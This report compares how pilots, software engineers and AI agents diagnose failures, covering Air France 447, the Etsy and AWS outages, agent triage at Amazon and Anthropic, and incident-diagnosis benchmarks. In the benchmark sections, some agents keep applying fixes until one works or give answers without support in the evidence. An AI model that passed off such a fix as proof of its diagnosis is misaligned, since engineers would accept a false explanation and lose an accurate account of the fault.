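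Every pilot recovered safely. They lost an average of 1,693 feet when the stall surprised them, compared with 1,508 feet when they expected it. They did not report significantly more anxiety when surprised, so the experiment provides little evidence about frightened crews. *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a later article by Landman, Groen and colleagues, warns that stress can severely impair the ability to change frames, and that even a minor surprise can prompt reflexes rather than analysis.

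An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) had similar results. According to Landman and colleagues, airline pilots in that experiment took longer to respond to unexpected events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised, so Landman and colleagues asked their own pilots to rate their surprise from 0 to 10. The average rating was 8.4 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one.

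In both experiments, surprise disrupted responses the pilots had already learned. Neither experiment can show how surprise affects a several-minute search for an unfamiliar fault. The best evidence on that comes from accidents.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving one co-pilot to fly the aircraft and another to monitor. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. In its 2012 final report, the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

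| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnect. The flying pilot takes over and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds", and soon starts reading out messages from the display. |
| About 0:20 to 0:45 | The monitoring pilot notices that they are climbing and asks the flying pilot to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
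| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 1:00 | All three airspeed displays are working again. The aircraft soon reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
| 1:32 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The flying pilot takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the airspeed readings fail again and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
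| 1:57 | Both co-pilots say they have no valid displays. About 15 seconds later, the flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 3:27 | The flying pilot says that they are about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterwards, both co-pilots are moving their controls at the same time. |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
| 4:23 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board died. |

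The original fault, a loss of airspeed readings, lasted about a minute. By the time the probes cleared, the climb had used up the aircraft's speed and it was stalling. The pilots now had a different problem that needed its own diagnosis. The BEA concluded that they probably never understood the loss of airspeed readings and never recognised the stall.

The automation gave the pilots little help in finding the first. The flight computers detected that the speeds disagreed, so they disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The display listed these consequences but not their cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The monitoring pilot quickly noticed the loss of airspeed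 readings, but neither pilot called for the procedure that dealt with it. They had practised that procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the flood of messages.

The search for the fault also took attention from flying. In the BEA's view, the monitoring pilot began to prioritize identifying the failure over watching the flight path, and so missed the start of the climb. At one point he switched the flying pilot's display to another source of air data, looked at the result and asked, "what is that". The switch was reasonable, but the original source was about to recover, so the display showed a false speed for longer than it would have otherwise.

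Some instruments may have contributed to the wrong response. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display, shows the pilot how to move the controls. The bars had disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. They came back automatically just before the long stall warning, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode. The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the bars and taken them as a reason to doubt the stall warning.

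The stall warning then became misleading. By design, the computers reject readings from the sensor that triggers it when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the aircraft had stalled so deeply that this kept happening. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot working by trial and error would have concluded that raising the nose was the right response.

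*Now you see it, now you don't* (Clewley and Nixon, 2021) suggests that intermittent signals cause trouble more widely. The study tested 65 airline pilots on events ranging from typical to untypical. People generally recognise typical examples of a category more easily, and in the study this advantage grew when the symptoms came and went.

The operators at Three Mile Island held on to one explanation, while the flying pilot of Air France 447 seems to have moved between two. He applied full thrust, which fits an attempt to recover from a stall. He also reduced thrust, said he had the impression that they "have speed", and tried to extend the speed brakes, which fits a fear of flying too fast. The aircraft's shaking could support either idea because pilots were taught to associate it with both, although an A330 shakes like this only near a stall.

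These are inferences from what the pilots said and did. The recorders did not store the right-hand speed display or the position of the flight director bars, so nobody can be sure what the flying pilot was looking at. The BEA lists several possible reasons for the first sharp climb and doesn't choose among them.

A fresh observer may have helped at Three Mile Island, but here the captain returned too late to fill that role. He found the aircraft falling fast, close to the height at which he had left it, and a colleague who said that they had "tried everything". To make sense of that, he would have had to ask what had happened over the last minute and a half, and he had no time. The BEA thinks the aircraft was probably past recovery by then.

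Regulators had classed the loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, the same class Boeing later gave MCAS. They expected pilots to keep control, diagnose the problem quickly and find what the BEA calls "the correct entry in the dictionary of procedures". Like the nuclear industry's old event-based procedures, this approach helps only if the crew first recognises the problem.

### How minor trouble goes sour

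Both accidents fit the pattern that Woods and Sarter call "going sour", an idea that came from research on incidents in operating theatres. In each case, the first fault was recoverable, but the responses to it did more damage than the fault. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck, and people switched off automation that was saving the plant. On Air France 447, the airspeed readings were lost for a minute, and a display and a warning may have encouraged a pilot to keep doing the wrong thing.

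Woods and Sarter give two reasons why such accidents are rare. Skilled people usually interrupt the sequence, and an accident also requires several other contributing factors, such as poor teamwork or an unusual situation. Because so many things contribute, an investigator can always find a small change that would have prevented the accident. They worry that people will make that change and ignore how complicated the whole system has become. Their concern is fair, but small changes can still be worth making. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the real position of the relief valve would have removed a source of confusion for very little money.

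People apply the category "going sour" after things have gone badly, when hindsight makes the missed clues look obvious, and they can easily overlook sequences that started the same way but ended well. The BEA examined other flights that had lost their airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. But they had stayed close to their flight path, and the readings came back. For this fault, keeping the aircraft steady seems to have mattered more than finding the right procedure. The BEA said that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and none of these flights had strayed far from its path. So nobody examined in advance why crews kept failing to use the procedure.

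## How software engineers diagnose outages in automated services

Engineers handling a software outage usually have more time than the pilots of Air France 447, who had less than five minutes and only each other to consult. The engineers can also call in colleagues, but they know much less about the system they are repairing. An airliner's controls stay much the same for years, while engineers may update a large website hundreds of times a day, and none of them understands all of it.

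### Working on a system nobody can see

A pilot can feel an aircraft shake, but an engineer can't see or touch a running program. *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), a report by the SNAFUcatchers research consortium, describes a "line of representation" made up of screens, keyboards and other interfaces, with the software and hardware running below it. Engineers see only the telemetry that reaches their screens and use mental models to infer what is producing it.

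Those models go out of date as colleagues change the software. According to the consortium, any one person's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system becomes more complex. It calls this rule "Woods' theorem", after the cockpit researcher David Woods, although the rule is a generalisation from experience that nobody has proved.

Telemetry can also point to the wrong component, because the one where a problem appears is often not the one at fault (Li, Anderson and colleagues, *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, 2026). The information needed for a diagnosis may also be scattered across several support systems, according to *Failures and Fixes* (2020).

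Engineers pool what they know, usually in a chat channel and often while working in different places. Maguire (2019) describes the start of an outage at a service with more than 77,000 users. At 9:22 a.m., a user asked whether others were getting the same error, and an on-call engineer opened an incident. A minute later, five people were checking logs and dashboards. The responders came up with eight hypotheses in less than seven minutes.

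### An hour at Etsy

Li and colleagues describe a standard sequence in which engineers detect a problem, narrow down where it is, find the cause, apply a fix and check that it worked. The response to an outage at the online marketplace Etsy, which involved eight engineers, was less orderly. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed the outage from chat transcripts, alerts, the times of code changes and logs of which graphs the engineers had opened, then interviewed engineers, using these records to prompt their memories. Acolyer's summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline.

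On 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing shoppers a personalised selection and showed a generic list of trending items instead. Reports began at 1:06 p.m., as the team responsible was starting a lunchtime session about the personalised selection.

At 1:18, the engineers noticed that a request for data to fill the homepage's sidebar had become much slower. A minute later, they were discussing whether to switch the sidebar off. By 1:32, they had traced the errors to requests for data about one closed shop. They first suspected the part of the sidebar that featured a shop, but at 1:36 they found that the link to the closed shop came from a post on Etsy's blog, which the sidebar also displayed. They unpublished the post, and between 2:00 and 2:15 they turned the sidebar back on without its blog section.

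The site normally kept copies of such data to avoid fetching it again. But it didn't keep copies of error responses, so every view of the homepage sent a new request for the missing shop, and one closed shop could slow the homepage for everybody.

The team discussed five hypotheses and looked for evidence for or against each. Meanwhile, almost everything they did to the site was meant to limit the harm and stabilise it, rather than restore it fully straight away. Allspaw identified four rules of thumb in their behaviour:

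- Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the problem.
- If there isn't one, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
- Choose the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble a recent incident or a memorably difficult one.
- When changing code during the outage, rely more on a colleague's review than on automated tests.

The engineers twice released changes without waiting for the tests to finish. That saves time, and a colleague following the outage may spot a danger that no test covers, but it also removes a safeguard when people are hurrying. The rule about recent changes helped little here because a closed shop and a blog post, rather than a software release, triggered the outage.

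These rules describe what one team did in one successful hour, so the study can't show whether they lead to faster or more accurate diagnoses than other approaches.

### Surprises among experts

The STELLA report came out of a two-day workshop in New York. Teams from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX each presented an incident, and researchers from Ohio State University looked for what the incidents had in common.

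One incident began with an attempt to set up a single test server. Somebody changed the automated instructions for building a server so that they installed the newest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages. An update process that ran every ten minutes found the new instructions and began applying them to several hundred servers. The new version failed to start. Because the updates were staggered, the site lost its servers gradually, and the engineers had to decide how many they could tolerate losing while they looked for the cause. Some of their monitoring tools depended on Apache, so they lost telemetry as well.

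The site kept running on a handful of servers that still had the old version because their update process was broken. The engineers had believed that installing one server couldn't affect the rest. As in the cockpit, the automation was following an instruction from people who hadn't realised how far it would apply.

In another case, a group of servers started up very slowly, and even a command to list files took minutes. The company had installed a tool that recorded every command engineers typed, partly to help them review incidents later. A separate program that processed these records had stalled, so each command had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out. These delays slowed the diagnosis, and the engineers considered this kind of cause only late in the response.

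SNAFUcatchers found that every case it studied surprised the people handling it, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." The weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before a minor event exposed them. The companies had sophisticated monitoring, but engineers relied heavily on typed commands and raw logs when something was broken or confusing. They treated the automation and monitoring programs as indirect or even opaque.

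They also judged an action much riskier when they didn't know the cause of the problem. This limits how far engineers can follow the advice to mitigate first and diagnose later. Switching off a sidebar is easy to reverse, but moving a whole business to a backup site may not be.

Colleagues could help by leaving the responders alone. Managers need to know how long a repair will take, but the responders are best able to estimate this, and every request for an update interrupts them.

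The companies chose which incidents to present, and in all three cases engineers had blocked or limited the damage. The workshop is therefore good evidence that experts' own systems can surprise them, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens or how diagnoses fail.

### Several explanations at once

Grayson's later study, *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, used chat logs from four incidents in the consortium's collection, supplemented by sessions with people who knew the incidents directly. Grayson charted the symptoms engineers saw, the actions they took, and each hypothesis as they proposed, tested, revised or dropped it. The article describes two cases in detail.

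In one outage, an alert woke a search engineer before dawn. Search, the monitoring charts and the website were all slow. Engineers switched to another group of servers, which didn't help. Half an hour in, some blamed the cache, which stores frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer, who had better access to the relevant measurements, ruled out the cache and found that traffic between two data centres was unusually high.

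About an hour into the outage, after the errors had stopped for no apparent reason, someone remembered a change to the backups. Earlier that week, engineers had set each data centre to store its backups in the other one. The change did no harm until the weekly backup started and filled the connection that the rest of the site needed. Following the rule about recent changes would have led to the right answer, but the outage came several days after the change, so it was easy to miss that the two were related.

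In the other case, a small share of requests vanished without setting off the normal alerts. Engineers remembered that they had recently added a rule diverting a little traffic to test servers. They removed those servers, but the errors continued. A network engineer with access to the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, then found an old diversion rule pointing to a server that no longer existed. The new rule had somehow reactivated the old one. Removing both rules stopped the errors, though the engineers never agreed on why the supposedly independent rules had interacted.

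In both cases, the first responders couldn't see the evidence that settled the diagnosis, but someone with different access could. More careful reasoning might not have been enough. Software companies often have good reasons to restrict access, but a diagnosis may then depend on whether someone with the right access is available.

Grayson found that teams often acted on several hypotheses and kept proposing new ones after committing to a plan. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, fixated on one explanation. A group chat may help, since anyone can read the competing ideas and add another. But the engineers gave priority to recent changes even when the evidence may have supported other explanations. Two incidents are also too few to show that teams on chat are less prone to fixation.

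### What public incident reports show

Automation played some part in all of these incidents, but case studies can't show how common that is. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports, for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-heal". Nash narrowed the 459 results to 189 reports and coded what automation had done in each, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it or hindering the repair.

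People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents involving automation. Automation could play more than one role in the same incident. For example, one automated system might raise the alarm about a problem that another had caused.

The 75% figure probably overstates how often people have to step in when automation handles a fault, because companies have little reason to publish a report about a fault that automation fixes before customers notice. The public reports do show that companies with extensive automation still regularly need people to repair their services, and that automation can make those repairs harder.

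### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia, and many AWS services that depended on it began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the automation that maintained DynamoDB's addresses.

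Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which converts a name into numerical addresses. These addresses change often as AWS adds equipment or works around failures. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations, so if one fails, the others can carry on.

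Suppose one Enactor is working on plan 10 while the newest plan is number 20. The numbers are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes:

1. The slow Enactor checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the Enactor begins updating a list of addresses, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. A second Enactor picks up plan 20 and quickly applies it everywhere.
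3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than number 20.
4. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 20 with plan 10. It made its only check at the start, so nothing stops it.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is so old. That plan is now in use, so every address for DynamoDB disappears with it.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that occurs only when separate processes act in a particular order. Each step made sense by itself. The clean-up was supposed to remove old plans, but it had no safeguard against removing one that was in use. This resembles the "literal-minded" automation that Dekker and Woods describe.

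Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to correct it by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one, but not against bad data that blocked all three.

The address record was emptied at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and by 12:38 a.m. engineers had identified it as the source of the outage. AWS doesn't say what other explanations they considered during those 50 minutes, so we can learn less about human reasoning from its account than from Etsy's chat logs. By 1:15, the engineers had temporarily fixed some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 they had restored all the DNS information.

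The disruption then continued for almost 12 more hours.

| Pacific time | Problem | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappeared | Restored them by 2:25 a.m. |
| 2:25 a.m. | The system managing physical servers couldn't catch up | Limited new work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14; it recovered by 5:28 |
| 5:30 a.m. | Health checks began removing working equipment | Turned off automatic failover at 9:36 |
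| 6:21 a.m. | New virtual servers waited too long for their network settings | Reduced the load; delays were back to normal by 10:36 |
| 11:23 a.m. | Limits on requests were still in place | Relaxed them gradually; server launches were normal by 1:50 p.m. |

### Why the first repair wasn't enough

Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS had trouble starting new ones. Its management system could place a new virtual server on a physical server only if it held a "lease" for that machine, a regularly renewed record of contact. Renewing a lease required the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to re-establish leases across the region, but so many attempts timed out that it stopped making progress.

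For example, suppose 50,000 servers need leases, the system can process 1,000 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. The first 10,000 servers get their leases in time. The other 40,000 attempts expire, and the system adds 40,000 new ones to the end of the queue. If it still has to work through the expired attempts, it takes 40 minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then, so it stays busy but never catches up.

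AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, so looking for a broken part would not have helped. AWS had no established recovery procedure, so its engineers had to work out a response while taking care not to make matters worse. They tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. Li and colleagues cite a Google figure that a good playbook, a set of instructions for a known kind of incident, cuts the average repair time to about a third.

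The recovery then caused another automation surprise. AWS was bringing new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so load balancer health checks failed even when the equipment was working. The automation removed this equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This cycle overloaded the checking system, which caused further delays and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, the automation repeatedly took a protective action in response to misleading readings.

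Monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m. SiliconANGLE (2025), which didn't give a time zone, reported that AWS identified the cause of its network problems at 8:43. The time was probably Pacific, since 8:43 Eastern would have been more than an hour before monitoring detected the problem. If so, this diagnosis took nearly two hours, more than twice as long as the original one. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36, which put the healthy equipment back into service.

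Some customers' databases were unavailable for much longer because an AWS data analysis service automatically tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but couldn't launch the replacements. Operators finished restoring the databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

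### How much carries over from the cockpit

Evidence from software operations directly supports several findings from aviation and nuclear power. Experts form wrong models of their own systems and discover the errors when something surprising happens. Problems spread and create more work for responders, as Woods and Patterson's escalation principle predicts. Engineers also act to limit harm while still looking for the cause, and automation sometimes hampers them. These patterns appear at several companies, and most of them also appear in an account of the Amazon outage that the researchers had no part in writing.

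Allspaw's thesis, the STELLA workshop and Grayson's study cover no more than eight incidents between them. They also share methods and ideas that come largely from Woods and his colleagues, so their findings are less independent than they look. Researchers who expect surprise and escalation may be more likely to notice them in a chat log.

The experimental findings apply to on-call engineers mostly by analogy. None of these studies compares engineers who have more automation with engineers who have less, so they can't test whether the lumberjack effect applies to on-call work. Nor do they measure how much an unexpected alert slows a practised response, though Landman and colleagues measured a similar effect in pilots. In *A Mature Role for Automation*, a post for web engineers on the blog Kitchen Soap, Allspaw observed that discussions of automation's limits often draw on aviation, where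 there is far more research and accidents can kill people.

In *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers and proposed that long periods of troubleshooting can deplete attention and lead to cognitive fatigue. That is plausible for outages that last all night, but interviews can't measure how much accuracy engineers lose. *ARFBench* (2026) uses incident discussions from the monitoring company Datadog, where engineers posted graphs and debated causes as they worked, to test AI models. Researchers could also use such records to measure how often engineers settle on a wrong explanation and how long they take to abandon it.

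## How well AI agents diagnose outages, and how their advice affects engineers

Some software teams now have an AI agent start diagnosing a fault when an alert fires. The agent can read logs far faster than a person can, so a written diagnosis may be ready by the time the on-call engineer opens a laptop. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer starts investigating with a false explanation that looks well researched.

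### From alert to written diagnosis

An AI agent investigates an outage much as a person does. Li and colleagues built one that proposes a possible cause, works out what else it should find if that cause is right, and checks for it. For example, if a service keeps crashing because a settings file is missing, its configuration should refer to a file that doesn't exist. If the file is there, the agent rejects that cause and tries another.

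Most agents start every investigation from scratch. Li and colleagues compare each one to "a freshly hired on-call engineer". Their agent saves what it learns from each incident. In tests on 11 applications, this cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that triages incidents in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The agent runs on the same software that Kiro's customers use, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

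At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm signaled that answers from one of the AI models behind Kiro were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and another program started an agent to work on it. The agent had read-only access to the team's cloud accounts and could open the matching playbook from an index of 107. It posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with each claim linked to the query behind it.

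According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent is therefore much less dangerous than one that freely changes settings, although the other 3.1% of its calls still need controls.

The agent quickly narrowed the cause of the stalled answers to either a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity. These need different repairs, so the engineer still had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating the capacity problem to others. A single night's success, picked by the vendor, can't show how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

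Another of Somarouthu's examples shows more clearly what an agent can add. An alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent used records to match every error to the group of servers that had handled the request. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not in the middle of a weekend night. The agent found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups, which led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system.

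### Errors that turned out to be fraud

In his March 2026 talk, Palcuie described one success and one repeated failure with Claude. The success came on New Year's Eve, when Anthropic's servers began returning errors for the Claude Opus 4.5 model. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and within seconds it traced the errors to code that processes images.

That code had been running for weeks without this problem, so Claude looked at some of the failing requests. Each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they had all started at around the same time. Claude then checked the accounts' creation dates and found about 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same email pattern. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud, so the engineers should stop looking at the errors.

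Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as a bug and not called the team that deals with account abuse. In this case, the agent widened the search, but it had a guide Palcuie had written on how requests travel through Anthropic's systems, and another file that listed where to find the company's data. In the outages that Grayson studied, a colleague with different access often had the deciding evidence. An agent may reach such evidence sooner, but only if the company gives it access.

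### A lost cache that looks like a rush of customers

The failure Palcuie describes involves a cache. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Processing that text takes a lot of computing, so the servers save the results in the cache and reuse them. If they lose those results, they have to reprocess many conversations from the beginning.

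Suppose customers send 1,000 messages a minute, and a cache holds saved results for half of the conversations. The servers then have to process only the other 500 in full. If the cache fails, they have to process all 1,000. Their workload doubles even though customers are sending no more messages than before, and errors appear because the servers can't keep up.

In Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Every time he asks Claude what happened, it answers that request volume increased and that Anthropic needs more servers.

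The broken cache produced the same graph that a real rush of customers would, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, someone has to find a measurement that would differ between the two, such as how many messages customers sent or how often the servers found the saved results they needed. Adding servers might eventually ease the overload, but it would leave the cache broken.

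Palcuie has corrected Claude on this "six, seven times". A note in its instructions fixes this particular case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations too. He also says new team members immediately believe the capacity explanation. He doesn't believe it, because he has seen this outage many times.

Palcuie admits that people make the same mistake. They see two lines move together on a graph and blame the latest release, which was the Etsy engineers' first rule of thumb. He concludes that engineers can't yet trust language models with incident response, although he now turns to Claude before his own dashboards. His experience is with models from late 2025 and early 2026, and with one company's systems.

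### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers test agents more systematically by breaking a test system and checking whether an agent can find what they broke. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 such problems. Each gives the agent a fixed set of records from an incident, including alerts, logs and a map of how the services connect. In one problem, requests to a website's front end fail, and the agent has to find the network rule that blocks them.

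An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero. If it names them all, its score is the percentage of its answers that are correct. Naming only the network rule scores 100%, and adding one component that didn't cause the outage lowers the score to 50%.

When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.7, with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), which describes the original version of the test, found that agents resolved only 11.4% of reliability problems. The original version scored agents differently, so the three figures don't form a single trend.

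Longer investigations did not necessarily score higher. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per problem and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on RCAtlas, a set of 90 cases from eight public collections. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol got 88.9% of cases right on its first answer, compared with 5.5% for random guessing. Each case took less than five minutes and cost about 26 cents.

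Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from the scoring. If an agent names the right cause first and then adds two wrong ones, RCAtlas counts the answer as correct, but ITBench-AA gives it only a third of the marks.

Both benchmarks use stored records. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents investigate and repair a running test system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps introducing new faults while the agent is still working on earlier ones.

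| Benchmark | What the agent works on | What earns a high score | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis and IBM | Stored records of 59 incidents | Naming every cause and nothing else | 56.2% (November 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues | Stored records of 90 incidents | Naming a true cause first | 88.9% (October 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| SREGym, Clark and colleagues | 90 problems on a running system | Describing the cause correctly | 72.6% (May 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
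| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults on a running system | Grouping the alerts, finding each fault and repairing it | 41.3 out of 100 (September 2026) | Tests used Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model |

These scores go out of date quickly, and some didn't reflect the best models available even when they were published. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test Anthropic's Fable or Opus models, for example. They also compared their agents only with other programs, so a score of 88.9% doesn't show whether an agent would beat an experienced engineer.

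### How the tests differ from a live outage

Bi and colleagues kept 348 of the 542 cases they checked, excluding any with several faults, with trouble already under way before the fault, or with no sign of the fault in the telemetry. This screening makes the test fair, but operators also have to diagnose the kinds of incidents it excludes. At Three Mile Island, for example, a slight leak was already distorting one of the readings before the accident began.

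Even a simple failure can be difficult to diagnose when the broken service logs no errors. In one RCAtlas case, a shop's inventory service stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors because no requests were reaching it, while the shopping cart that depended on it logged many. Agents that chose their own queries found the refused connections and the drop in inventory's traffic from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Two agents with built-in procedures traced the failure no further than the cart. One followed steps that didn't include reading the logs, and the other looked only at calls a service had received.

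Across the whole benchmark, simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model were right in 65% to 77% of cases on three mid-priced models, compared with 16% to 53% for published agents with built-in procedures. Bi and colleagues did not test whether removing the procedures from one of those agents would improve it, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

The same agent can also give different answers to the same case. With GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, agents solved about a third of the cases in only one or two of three attempts. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 7% or 8%. An engineer using a weaker model might get a wrong diagnosis when a second run would have given the right one.

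Agents diagnosing a running system also have to ignore irrelevant events. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances, such as a program crashing and restarting, every agent's diagnoses got worse, and the best agent's score fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents' behavior looked a lot like fixation in people. All of them treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for, even when it was one of the disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly it was pursuing.

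Faults below the application were especially hard to diagnose. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors, the two agents they describe blamed the application in every run and never checked the disk. The agents also did badly on overloads that continue after their trigger is gone, like the "congestive collapse" in the Amazon outage of October 2025. For such overloads, they found one of the two interacting causes but never both.

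A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still fixed the problem 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some kept trying fixes until one worked, while others applied a standard remedy for the symptom. An engineer who sees the service recover could easily conclude that a false explanation was correct. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a related problem in the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, where a large share of correct answers lacked support in the evidence.

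Tian and colleagues' test is closest to a bad night on call. Nobody tells the agent what the problem is, so it has to work out which alerts in a stream belong together. On average, about six faults were active at once, and in one of the three test applications, 76% of alerts could have come from more than one fault. Agents often located faults but almost never repaired them in time. But the test is deliberately harsher than a normal hour on call. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the agent could act only in short sessions two minutes apart.

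*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using toy systems and offers 20 tasks built on real open-source applications. More realistic software will help, but some evidence never appears in telemetry. In one of Grayson's cases, engineers solved the outage when somebody remembered a change to the backups. An agent can find such a change only if somebody recorded it where the agent can look.

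### Automation bias

An imperfect agent may still be useful if engineers catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence, makes them less likely to do so. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A person makes an error of commission by following bad advice, such as to add servers when the cache is broken, and an error of omission by missing a problem the machine didn't mention, such as a failing disk.

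Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is right nine times in ten, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour. An engineer who never checks loses an average of six minutes per incident (0.1 × 60), so a check that catches every mistake is worth making only if it takes less than six minutes. Automation bias is a problem when people skip checks that would, on average, save more time than they take.

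Most of the experimental evidence comes from outside software operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort is worrying for on-call work, because engineers may have to search several systems at night to check a diagnosis.

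Medical experiments suggest that AI advice does mislead people, but to a limited extent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of decisions in pathology, AI advice improved performance overall but also led people into mistakes they probably would not have made alone, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect a difference. People under time pressure did seem to give answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

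Experts may be less vulnerable to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This is only a count of a few studies, but on-call engineers are experts with a strong interest in the outcome, so the large effects found among online workers probably don't fully apply to them.

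Engineers may trust an agent too little. *Log-Insight* (2026) introduced a tool that diagnoses incidents from logs, but engineers hesitated to act on its summaries during serious outages. The developers had the tool list its evidence in its reports, for example that one server's address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. Engineers could check such a figure in less than 30 seconds, and they told the developers that this made the reports usable.

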